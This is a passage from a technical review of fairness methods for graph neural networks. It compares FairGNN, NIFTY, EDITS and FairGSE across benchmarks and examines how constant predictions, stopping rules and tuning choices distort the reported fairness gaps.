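AUC depends on how a model ranks people, while accuracy, F1 and both fairness gaps usually depend on which scores are above 0.5. If every score is above 0.5, every decision is the same, but the ranking can still be informative. For example, suppose a model sorts the 1,000 German clients into two tiers:

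| Score | Good clients | Bad clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 420 | 60 |
| 0.54 | 280 | 240 |

The scores are accurate, since about 88% of the upper tier and 54% of the lower tier are good risks. A randomly chosen good client scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the two scores are equal with probability 0.44. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model still approves everyone, so both fairness gaps are 0.

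With the bank's costs, approval is worthwhile only if the chance of a good outcome is above 5/6, or 83%. The bank would therefore approve only the upper tier, at a cost of 60 × 5 + 280 = 580. If 400 of the 480 people in that tier are men and 80 are women, the bank would approve 58% of the dataset's 690 men and 26% of its 310 women, a ΔSP of 0.32 that the earlier cut-off had hidden.

When Qian and colleagues tested FairGNN on NBA and kept the version with the highest AUC, its AUC was 79.8, but its F1 and both fairness gaps were 0 because the model gave every player the negative label. The method proposed in *Fair Graph Neural Network with Supervised Contrastive Regularization* (2024) may have the same problem on German credit, where its F1 was 82.38, with a standard deviation of only 0.11, and its AUC was 66.

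### High false positive rates and FairGSE

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative label who get a positive prediction. Ye and colleagues argue that many fairness methods reduce ΔSP and ΔEO by predicting the positive label for almost everyone, which they call the "FPR shortcut". Their results on Credit defaulter are the best evidence for this. The table gives percentages, with balanced accuracies calculated from the accuracies, the false positive rates and the 77.9% share of positive labels.

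| Method | Accuracy | FPR | Balanced accuracy | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone positive | 77.9 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| GCN | 75.7 | 46.0 | 68 | 14.6 |
| EDITS | 73.4 | 42.7 | 68 | 11.5 |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0 | 78.4 | 57 | 1.6 |
| FairGP | 78.0 | 84.7 | 56 | 0.7 |
| FairSIN | 77.9 | 99.8 | 50 | 0.5 |
| FairGSE | 75.1 | 41.5 | 69 | 5.1 |

DAB-GNN, FairSIN and FairGP (a graph transformer method) have the three lowest gaps of any trained model in the table. They also have the highest accuracies, so a reader comparing only accuracy and ΔSP would choose one of them, even though their balanced accuracies are close to the 50% of a constant prediction. FairSIN's AUC is still 72, so a higher cut-off could produce more useful decisions from the same scores, but it might also increase ΔSP.

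FairSIN probably predicts that nearly every customer will not default, including almost all of those who later do, although Ye and colleagues describe it as labelling nearly every customer a defaulter. The positive label almost certainly means no default, because otherwise the default rate would be 78%, which is implausible for credit cards.

Their remedy, FairGSE, reweights links to raise the graph's structural entropy:

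H = −Σ (d_v / D) log₂(d_v / D_g) − Σ (c_g / D) log₂(D_g / D)

The first sum is over people and the second is over groups. In these sums, d_v is the total weight of person v's links, D_g is the sum of these totals in group g (in the first sum, the person's own group), D is the sum over everyone, and c_g is the weight of the links between g and the other group. In the six-person graph, H is 1.70 bits. A graph of six people can reach at most log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, when everyone has the same number of links and every link joins the two groups.

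Training has three parts:

1. FairGSE adjusts the link weights to raise the entropy.
2. The same GNN encodes the original graph and the reweighted one. A contrastive loss makes each person's two vectors similar to each other and different from other people's.
3. After each epoch, the weights in the original graph move 0.01% of the way towards the learned ones. The classifier uses this slowly changing graph.

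Even after 1,000 epochs, step 3 would cover less than 10% of the distance to a fixed set of learned weights, so the reweighted graph affects predictions mainly through the training of the shared GNN. The signs in the printed objective are also worth checking before implementing the method. The objective subtracts a loss already defined as minus the entropy, so minimizing it as written would lower the entropy.

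The two theorems guarantee little, because they bound ΔSP and the FPR by how far the graph's entropy falls below a stated maximum that no graph can reach. For the six-person graph, the stated maximum is 3.58 bits, one bit above the highest possible entropy. The bound on ΔSP is therefore at least √2, or 1.41, which excludes no values because ΔSP cannot exceed 1. Given the sizes of the two age groups in Credit defaulter, the bound on ΔSP is never below 0.93, and the bound on the FPR is always above 1.

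FairGSE's measured results are more persuasive than its theory. It reduced the GCN's ΔSP on Credit defaulter by about two thirds without lowering balanced accuracy. The small drop in FPR may be chance, because the GCN's FPR had a standard deviation of 11.4 points. When Ye and colleagues replaced the learned link weights with random changes to the graph, the fairness gaps stayed fairly small but the FPR rose sharply. This supports their view that the learned weights help prevent the shortcut.

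According to its abstract, FairGSE reduces the false positive rate by 39% compared with the best fairness methods. That figure matches a comparison with FairVGNN on Pokec-n, where FairGSE's rate was 18.5% and FairVGNN's was 30.4%. FairGP's rate was 19.0%, almost the same as FairGSE's.

The FPR is not enough on its own either, since a model that rejects everyone has an FPR of 0. Balanced accuracy can be used to detect constant predictions, because it is 0.5 whether a model accepts everyone or rejects everyone.

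### Which version of the network to test

Training changes a network's weights in every epoch, so researchers must decide which epoch's version to test. For an ordinary classifier, they usually choose by performance on validation data. For a fairness method, the choice also determines how much accuracy they give up for a smaller gap between groups. Qian and colleagues found three rules in use and applied each to NIFTY with a GCN on the German credit dataset.

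| Rule | Accuracy | F1 | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps among epochs with accuracy and AUC above preset thresholds | 69.2 | 81.4 | 2.58 | 0.63 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2 | 80.3 | 8.16 | 4.62 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.6 | 68.6 | 5.55 | 1.02 |

Switching from the first rule to the second more than tripled ΔSP, from 2.58 to 8.16, while accuracy stayed the same. A reader could easily mistake a difference this large for an improvement from a new method.

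FairGNN's released code uses the first rule. The rules also differed within a single paper. Agarwal and colleagues chose NIFTY's version by validation loss, but chose the version of FairGNN they compared it with by AUC. This may have disadvantaged FairGNN, because AUC doesn't measure fairness and the highest AUC may come before debiasing has had much effect. In their results on German credit, FairGNN had a ΔSP of 38.1, compared with 15.1 for NIFTY.

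A later version of Qian and colleagues' paper gives some reason for caution about the size of the effect. Its main text repeats the values in the table, but its revised appendix gives ΔSP values of 1.67, 1.09 and 6.86 for the same three rules, so validation loss now gives the smallest gap instead of the largest. For FairGNN on Pokec-n, the first rule gave a ΔSP of 0.70 in the original appendix and 8.08 in the revised one. The appendices list no standard deviations, and results seem to vary at least as much between reruns as between rules.

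*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) also found that the stopping rule strongly affected fairness scores for synthetic graphs, although the choice of fairness method mattered most overall.

Qian and colleagues propose a single rule for all methods:

1. Find the highest validation accuracy, AUC and F1 that the network reaches in any epoch.
2. Keep the epochs in which all three scores are at least a set fraction of those values.
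3. Among these, choose the epoch with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO on the validation data.

This adapts to each dataset, so nobody has to set an accuracy threshold by hand, but someone still has to choose the fraction. The printed algorithm tries each fraction from 95% down to 90% in one-point steps and keeps the fairest epoch found. Every epoch that passes at a higher fraction also passes at 90%, so the result is the same as using 90% alone.

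For example, suppose the highest accuracy is 70% and two epochs pass the tests for AUC and F1. The first has an accuracy of 67% and gaps that add up to 6.0 points, and the second has 63.5% and 5.9 points. With a fraction of 95%, accuracy must be at least 66.5%, so the rule selects the first. With 90%, the minimum is 63%, so the rule selects the second, although its accuracy is 3.5 points lower and its gaps are only 0.1 points smaller. This may be one reason why FairGNN and NIFTY were no more accurate than an MLP on some graphs in the comparison.

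The proposed rule also favours constant predictions. On Credit defaulter, calling everyone positive gives close to the highest accuracy and F1 that these networks reach, and it reduces the gaps to zero. Only the AUC requirement can exclude an epoch that does this, and a model can meet that requirement while still calling everyone positive. This could explain why four of the MLP's five runs appear to have produced constant predictions.

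Replacing accuracy and F1 with balanced accuracy would fix this. If the highest balanced accuracy were 68%, as it was for Ye and colleagues' GCN, an epoch would need at least 61% to qualify, and a constant prediction would score only 50%.

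## How the three methods compare on accuracy, fairness and cost

Published results for FairGNN, NIFTY and EDITS on German credit disagree so much that they support almost any ranking. The table shows figures from four papers, all obtained with a GCN. Each cell gives AUC and then ΔSP, in per cent.

| Source | Plain GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY | EDITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 74.0 / 41.9 | 75.2 / 38.1 | 70.3 / 15.1 | – |
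| Dong and colleagues | 74.5 / 43.1 | – | – | 71.0 / 2.0 |
| Qian and colleagues | 73.8 / 36.7 | 62.5 / 1.8 | 69.3 / 4.8 | – |
| *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* | 67.4 / 32.4 | 52.9 / 14.2 | 62.9 / 0.26 | 60.0 / 0.18 |

The plain GCN has a ΔSP between 32 and 43 points in every paper, but the values for the three methods vary much more. The largest ΔSP is 21 times the smallest for FairGNN, 58 times for NIFTY and 11 times for EDITS. NIFTY has a smaller ΔSP than FairGNN in two papers and a larger one in the third.

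### Why the German credit results disagree

Different test sets explain only part of the spread in ΔSP. German credit has 1,000 clients, 31% of them women, so a test set with a quarter of the data has about 78 women and 172 men. On a sample that small, a classifier that approved 70% of clients regardless of gender would typically show a ΔSP of about 5 points by chance. That could account for the difference between 1.8 and 4.8, but not between 1.8 and 38.1.

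The stopping rule matters more for FairGNN. The version Agarwal and colleagues selected by AUC scored close to the plain GCN on both measures, while the one Qian and colleagues selected had a tiny gap but made the same decision for nearly every node.

The studies also tuned NIFTY differently. Agarwal and colleagues fixed the weight of its similarity loss at 0.6, while Qian and colleagues tried four values. Qian and colleagues searched 72 combinations of settings for NIFTY and 288 for FairGNN, so FairGNN had more chances to reach a small gap. Those settings may still have suited FairGNN badly. If β is the adversary's weight, as in FairGNN's objective, three of the four β values they tried were at least 100 times the largest that Dai and Wang recommended.

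The settings of EDITS also have a large effect on fairness. One of them, μ₁, is the weight that keeps the features near their original values. In a test by Dong and colleagues, lowering μ₁ from 10 to 0.1 cut ΔSP from 19.9 to 4.6 points, while F1 fell only from 80.7 to 80.0.

The papers may not have used the same graph. Dong and colleagues list 22,242 links, and Qian and colleagues list 21,742. The difference of 500 is half the number of clients, which suggests that one count includes a link from each client to themselves. Such links would not explain why *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* lists 24,970.

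The two smallest gaps in the table, both from that benchmark, are hard to believe. EDITS was 62% accurate and NIFTY 64%. Approving everyone would have been about 70% accurate, so both models must have approved some applicants and rejected others, and chance alone should have produced gaps of several points.

The standard deviation for EDITS is also impossible as printed. The benchmark gives a ΔSP of 0.18 ± 1.78 over three runs, but three non-negative numbers with a mean of 0.18 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.18 × √3, or 0.31. The researchers may have averaged signed differences between the groups and removed the sign afterwards. Differences of 1.8, −1.7 and 0.44 points would average 0.18 with a standard deviation of about 1.8, although their average size is 1.3. Five other ΔSP values in the benchmark have the same problem, including the lowest on each Pokec graph.

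### A benchmark of ten methods

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* tested all three methods with PyGDebias, a Python library that its authors maintain. Two of those authors, Yushun Dong and Jundong Li, also created EDITS and co-authored three of the other nine methods in the benchmark.

Seven of the ten methods aim to reduce gaps between groups: FairGNN, NIFTY, EDITS, FairVGNN, FairEdit, Fairwalk and CrossWalk. CrossWalk resembles Fairwalk but steers random walks across group boundaries. The other three methods, InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE, aim for individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar predictions.

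Five of the seven datasets are familiar. The other two, AMiner-S and AMiner-L, are new graphs built from records of scientific papers. They link researchers who have written a paper together, with 39,424 people in AMiner-S and 129,726 in AMiner-L. The task is to predict a researcher's main field, and the sensitive attribute is the continent where they work.

For each method, the researchers used a grid search to find the settings with the lowest validation loss and averaged the results of three runs. The table again gives AUC and ΔSP.

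| Dataset | GCN | Fairwalk | FairGNN | NIFTY | EDITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 64.2 / 10.4 | 64.9 / 0.6 | 69.5 / 2.1 | 62.6 / 2.5 | Out of memory |
| Pokec-n | 67.1 / 14.7 | 61.5 / 0.3 | 68.5 / 8.1 | 66.8 / 2.4 | Out of memory |
| Credit defaulter | 62.6 / 20.6 | 55.5 / 6.2 | 56.7 / 2.5 | 61.9 / 12.5 | 61.1 / 10.7 |
| Recidivism | 84.6 / 8.5 | 72.1 / 4.7 | 92.9 / 7.5 | 85.6 / 7.9 | 92.3 / 7.4 |
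| AMiner-S | 82.0 / 7.3 | 65.4 / 3.1 | 86.2 / 5.4 | 79.3 / 3.3 | Out of memory |
| AMiner-L | 86.8 / 6.8 | 88.7 / 4.3 | Out of memory | 86.6 / 5.9 | Out of memory |

NIFTY did best on the two Pokec graphs, where it removed at least three quarters of the GCN's gap and lowered AUC by less than 2 points. FairGNN beat the GCN on both measures on Pokec-z, Pokec-n, Recidivism and AMiner-S. On Recidivism, FairGNN and EDITS had AUCs about 8 points higher than the GCN's, but none of the three methods reduced ΔSP by more than 1.2 points.

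FairGNN's result on Credit defaulter looks wrong. Its accuracy is 79.9% with a standard deviation of 14.1, so at least one of the three runs would have to reach 88%, far above what other models achieve on this dataset. Its ΔSP of 2.5 is also one of the values with an impossible standard deviation.

Every group-fairness method ran on German credit, Credit defaulter and Recidivism. Ranking the models by ΔSP on each, with 1 for the smallest gap, gives these averages:

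| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| CrossWalk | 3.0 |
| Fairwalk | 3.3 |
| FairEdit | 4.0 |
| EDITS | 4.3 |
| FairVGNN | 4.7 |
| DeepWalk | 5.0 |
| FairGNN | 5.7 |
| NIFTY | 6.0 |
| Plain GCN | 9.0 |

DeepWalk learns embeddings from ordinary random walks and does nothing to improve fairness, yet it ranks above FairGNN and NIFTY. The benchmark attributes the low gaps of the random-walk methods partly to their ignoring people's features, which removes one source of bias. But these methods also ignore most of the information that predicts the label. On German credit and Credit defaulter, all three random-walk methods had AUCs between 51 and 57, and near-random predictions tend to have small gaps.

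Treating similar people alike does not necessarily treat groups alike. On German credit, ΔSP was 33.0 for the plain GCN in this part of the benchmark, compared with 34.2, 39.2 and 42.3 for the individual-fairness methods InFoRM, GUIDE and REDRESS. If men and women have different records, a model can give similar predictions to people with similar records and still approve far more men.

EDITS and FairEdit each ran out of memory on four of the seven graphs, FairVGNN on two and FairGNN on one. NIFTY ran on all of them. EDITS uses a matrix of all pairs of nodes, which takes 3.6 GB on Credit defaulter, where it ran, and 6.2 GB on AMiner-S, where it failed. The appendix lists a 48 GB graphics card, so EDITS probably stores many such matrices at once, although the 5,694 features in AMiner-S also use memory.

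FairGNN's failure on AMiner-L may come from the code, since the method doesn't require a matrix of all node pairs. If the code stored one anyway, it would take 67 GB on AMiner-L, where FairGNN failed, but only 18 GB on Pokec-z, where it ran.

EDITS was also the slowest of the group-fairness methods on the Credit defaulter dataset. Fairwalk and CrossWalk took longer than most of the GNN methods but only slightly longer than DeepWalk, so most of their running time goes into the walks rather than the debiasing.

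The benchmark's advice for practitioners is to use Fairwalk or CrossWalk when small gaps between groups matter most, FairVGNN, EDITS, FairEdit or NIFTY for a balance between accuracy and fairness, and FairGNN when they also want similar accuracy in both groups. The advice on EDITS and FairEdit can apply only to small graphs.

### Larger graphs built from encyclopedic data

*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (October 2025) tested FairGNN and NIFTY on much larger graphs, built from the knowledge graphs YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Marie Curie, child, Irène Joliot-Curie". Yuya Sasaki, who wrote the paper, took the people from these knowledge graphs and linked those with a recorded relationship, such as parent and child.

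In YAGO and DBpedia, the task is to separate people in politics, government, education and academia from people in arts and entertainment. The sensitive attribute is whether someone's nationality is Western. In Wikidata, which has 1.1 million people, the task is to identify politicians, and the sensitive attribute is gender.

Sasaki tested eight methods, including a plain GNN, with four backbones and three stopping rules, making 96 combinations. The test also included six older graphs. Each result is an average over five splits of the data (60% training, 20% validation, 20% testing). Sasaki left out EDITS on the grounds that FairSIN outperforms it. EDITS could hardly have run on the new graphs anyway, since a single matrix of all node pairs would take 65 GB for YAGO and 4.9 TB for Wikidata.

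The table shows accuracy and ΔSP with a GCN, using the version with the highest validation accuracy.

| Dataset | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY | FairDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit defaulter | 78.2 / 3.8 | 78.3 / 4.0 | 78.4 / 4.7 | 78.0 / 1.4 |
| Bail | 91.3 / 8.3 | 91.2 / 7.3 | 90.9 / 8.8 | 90.4 / 7.6 |
| Pokec-n, small version | 66.5 / 7.9 | 66.6 / 4.5 | 66.8 / 9.4 | 63.9 / 7.8 |
| Pokec-z, small version | 68.6 / 7.1 | 68.1 / 3.0 | 68.6 / 7.1 | 68.8 / 10.6 |
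| Pokec-n, full | 89.1 / 2.6 | 84.8 / 2.9 | 89.0 / 3.8 | 85.2 / 1.6 |
| Pokec-z, full | 90.1 / 6.3 | 87.6 / 6.7 | 90.1 / 6.4 | 89.1 / 9.8 |
| YAGO | 69.9 / 24.4 | 66.5 / 18.8 | 71.3 / 23.1 | 61.6 / 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 54.9 / 10.0 | 56.7 / 13.9 | 59.1 / 14.7 | 56.0 / 7.1 |
| Wikidata | 67.1 / 2.0 | 66.5 / 0.2 | 67.8 / 5.4 | 66.7 / 2.0 |

NIFTY had a larger ΔSP than the plain GCN on eight of the nine graphs, though the difference was negligible on the two Pokec-z graphs. It was more accurate than the GCN on seven. FairGNN had a smaller ΔSP than the GCN on five. Choosing model versions by accuracy works against fairness methods, but NIFTY still did poorly under a rule that also rewards small gaps. With that rule and H2GCN, a backbone designed for graphs in which neighbours often differ, NIFTY had a smaller gap than the plain network on only two of the eight graphs where it ran, while FairGNN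 again had a smaller gap on five of nine.

Several rows are weak evidence about fairness because the models barely distinguish between people. On Wikidata, about 67% of the labelled people are politicians, so the GCN and FairGNN were no more accurate than labelling everyone a politician. FairGNN's gap is 0.2 points, probably because it labelled nearly everyone a politician. On DBpedia, 61% of people have the positive label, and every model in the table was less accurate than predicting that label for everyone.

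YAGO is the most useful of the new graphs. The positive label applies to 49% of the Western group and 47% of the other, so a model could reach parity without losing much accuracy. Yet the GCN's ΔSP was 24 points. FairGNN removed less than a quarter of this gap and NIFTY about a twentieth. FairDrop halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 8 points.

Sasaki found a clearer trade-off between accuracy and fairness on knowledge graphs than on the older graphs. Across methods, backbones and stopping rules, the correlation between AUC and ΔSP was 0.68 on YAGO, 0.70 on DBpedia and 0.87 on Wikidata, compared with −0.23 to 0.62 on the older graphs. The Wikidata correlation is high partly because of the labels. In that graph, 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians, so a model that identified politicians perfectly would have a ΔSP of 56 points.

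The same benchmark estimated how much of the variation in each score comes from the method, the backbone and the stopping rule. It used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The table gives the shares as percentages.

| Type of graph | Score | Method | Backbone | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made from tables | ΔSP | 55.1 | 6.5 | 38.4 |
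| Made from tables | ΔEO | 12.3 | 39.2 | 48.5 |
| Social network | ΔSP | 84.4 | 0.9 | 14.7 |
| Social network | ΔEO | 69.1 | 1.1 | 29.7 |
| Knowledge graph | ΔSP | 48.5 | 4.0 | 47.4 |
| Knowledge graph | ΔEO | 48.3 | 2.3 | 49.5 |

On knowledge graphs, the stopping rule mattered about as much as the fairness method. On YAGO, for example, H2GCN without any debiasing had a ΔSP of 7.3 instead of 24.4 when training used the stopping rule that rewards small gaps, though its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 58.9%.

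FairGNN and NIFTY both handled large graphs fairly well with a GCN backbone. On DBpedia, the plain GCN used 4.7 GB of graphics memory, FairGNN 4.3 GB and NIFTY 8.1 GB. FairGNN may have used slightly less than the plain GCN because Sasaki tuned each method separately, so their network sizes could differ. On Wikidata, all three ran with 32 to 34 GB, but NIFTY ran out of memory when the backbone was H2GCN.

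### Reruns in papers that propose rival methods

Many of the newest results for the three methods come from researchers promoting a competing method. They have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune the others, as in the EOSP comparison. The table shows ΔSP on Credit defaulter with a GCN, both from such reruns and from earlier results.

| Study | Year | Method proposed | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY | EDITS |
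|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2021 | NIFTY | 10.8 | 15.9 | 12.4 | – |
| Dong and colleagues | 2022 | EDITS | 12.9 | – | – | 9.1 |
| Qian and colleagues | 2024 | None | 11.5 | 4.4 | 8.6 | – |
| *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* | 2024 | None | 20.6 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues | 2025 | EOSP | 9.6 | 11.1 | – | – |
| Wang, Yin and colleagues | 2025 | Method for partly known groups | 11.7 | 12.3 | – | – |
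| Ye and colleagues | 2025 | FairGSE | 14.6 | – | – | 11.5 |
| *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* | 2025 | None | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 | – |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 2026 | FairSNR | – | – | 11.7 | – |

EDITS reduced the gap in all three studies that tested it, but the gap never fell below 9 points. NIFTY reduced it in two of the four studies that also report a plain GCN, and FairGNN in two of six. One of FairGNN's two reductions is the doubtful result from the 2024 benchmark.

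These results give little sign that rival papers understated how well NIFTY or EDITS performs. The FairSNR paper reports a slightly better figure for NIFTY than the NIFTY paper does. Ye and colleagues' figure for EDITS is 2.4 points worse than the original, but their baseline GCN was also less fair. FairGNN is harder to judge because Dai and Wang did not test it on this dataset. The low gaps in the knowledge-graph benchmark probably reflect a different graph. Its reported 304,754 links appear to count each link in both directions, so it has about a tenth as many distinct links as the graph in the EDITS paper.

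The studies agree more closely on Bail. In five of them, FairGNN's ΔSP was between 6.5 and 7.5 points, and in each it was 0.1 to 2 points lower than the plain GCN's. NIFTY's ΔSP ranged from 3.2 points in its own paper to 8.8 in the knowledge-graph benchmark.

Dai and Wang's strongest reported result for FairGNN was a ΔSP of 0.9 points on Pokec-z. Later studies of the full graph measured 2.1, 2.4, 6.3 and 6.7 points. The 6.7-point result comes from the knowledge-graph benchmark, where the plain GCN had a smaller gap than FairGNN. The GCN's accuracy was 90% in that benchmark, compared with about 70% in Dai and Wang's paper, so the two studies probably defined the labels differently.

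### Simpler changes to inputs or outputs

Merchant and Castillo (2023), in *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, asked whether simpler interventions would do as well. Their PFR-AX method changes the input data to make the two groups harder to separate. Their PostProcess method brings the groups' error rates closer together by changing some of the finished predictions, without altering the data or the network. They compared both with three existing interventions on four datasets and three kinds of GNN, and found that none had the best trade-off in every case.

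Changing a model's predictions takes little computation and is easy to control. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 20 of 50 in the other. Approving 10 more people in the second group brings both rates to 60% without retraining. But someone has to choose those 10 from the 30 rejected applicants, and a random choice ignores how likely each is to repay. The lender also needs to know each applicant's group when making the decision, which the law may forbid. This approach leaves the representation unchanged, so it cannot replace FairGNN, NIFTY or EDITS for anyone who wants to share embeddings or a cleaned graph.

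### Requirements and costs

The table lists what each method requires of its user. The last two rows draw on the two benchmarks.

| | FairGNN | NIFTY | EDITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership needed | Some people's; the released code also uses everyone's in the validation set | Everyone's, in training and prediction | Everyone's, while editing the graph |
| Task labels needed | Yes | Yes | Only to train the GNN afterwards |
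| What it changes | The GNN's weights | The GNN's weights, with normalized self-weights | Features and links |
| What it optimizes | Low classification loss, a failing adversary and low covariance between predictions and groups | Low classification loss and similar representations for original and altered copies | Small distances between the groups' features, before and after spreading along links |
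| A new GNN or task | Requires new training and tuning | Requires new training and tuning | Can reuse the edited graph, though link prediction suffers |
| Extra computation | A group estimator and an adversary | Two altered copies of the graph in each epoch | A weight for every pair of people and a small network for every feature |
| Memory | Similar to a plain GCN | Up to 1.7 times a plain GCN's | Ran out on every graph with more than 30,000 people |
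| Largest graph completed | 1,108,347 people | 1,108,347 people | 30,000 people |
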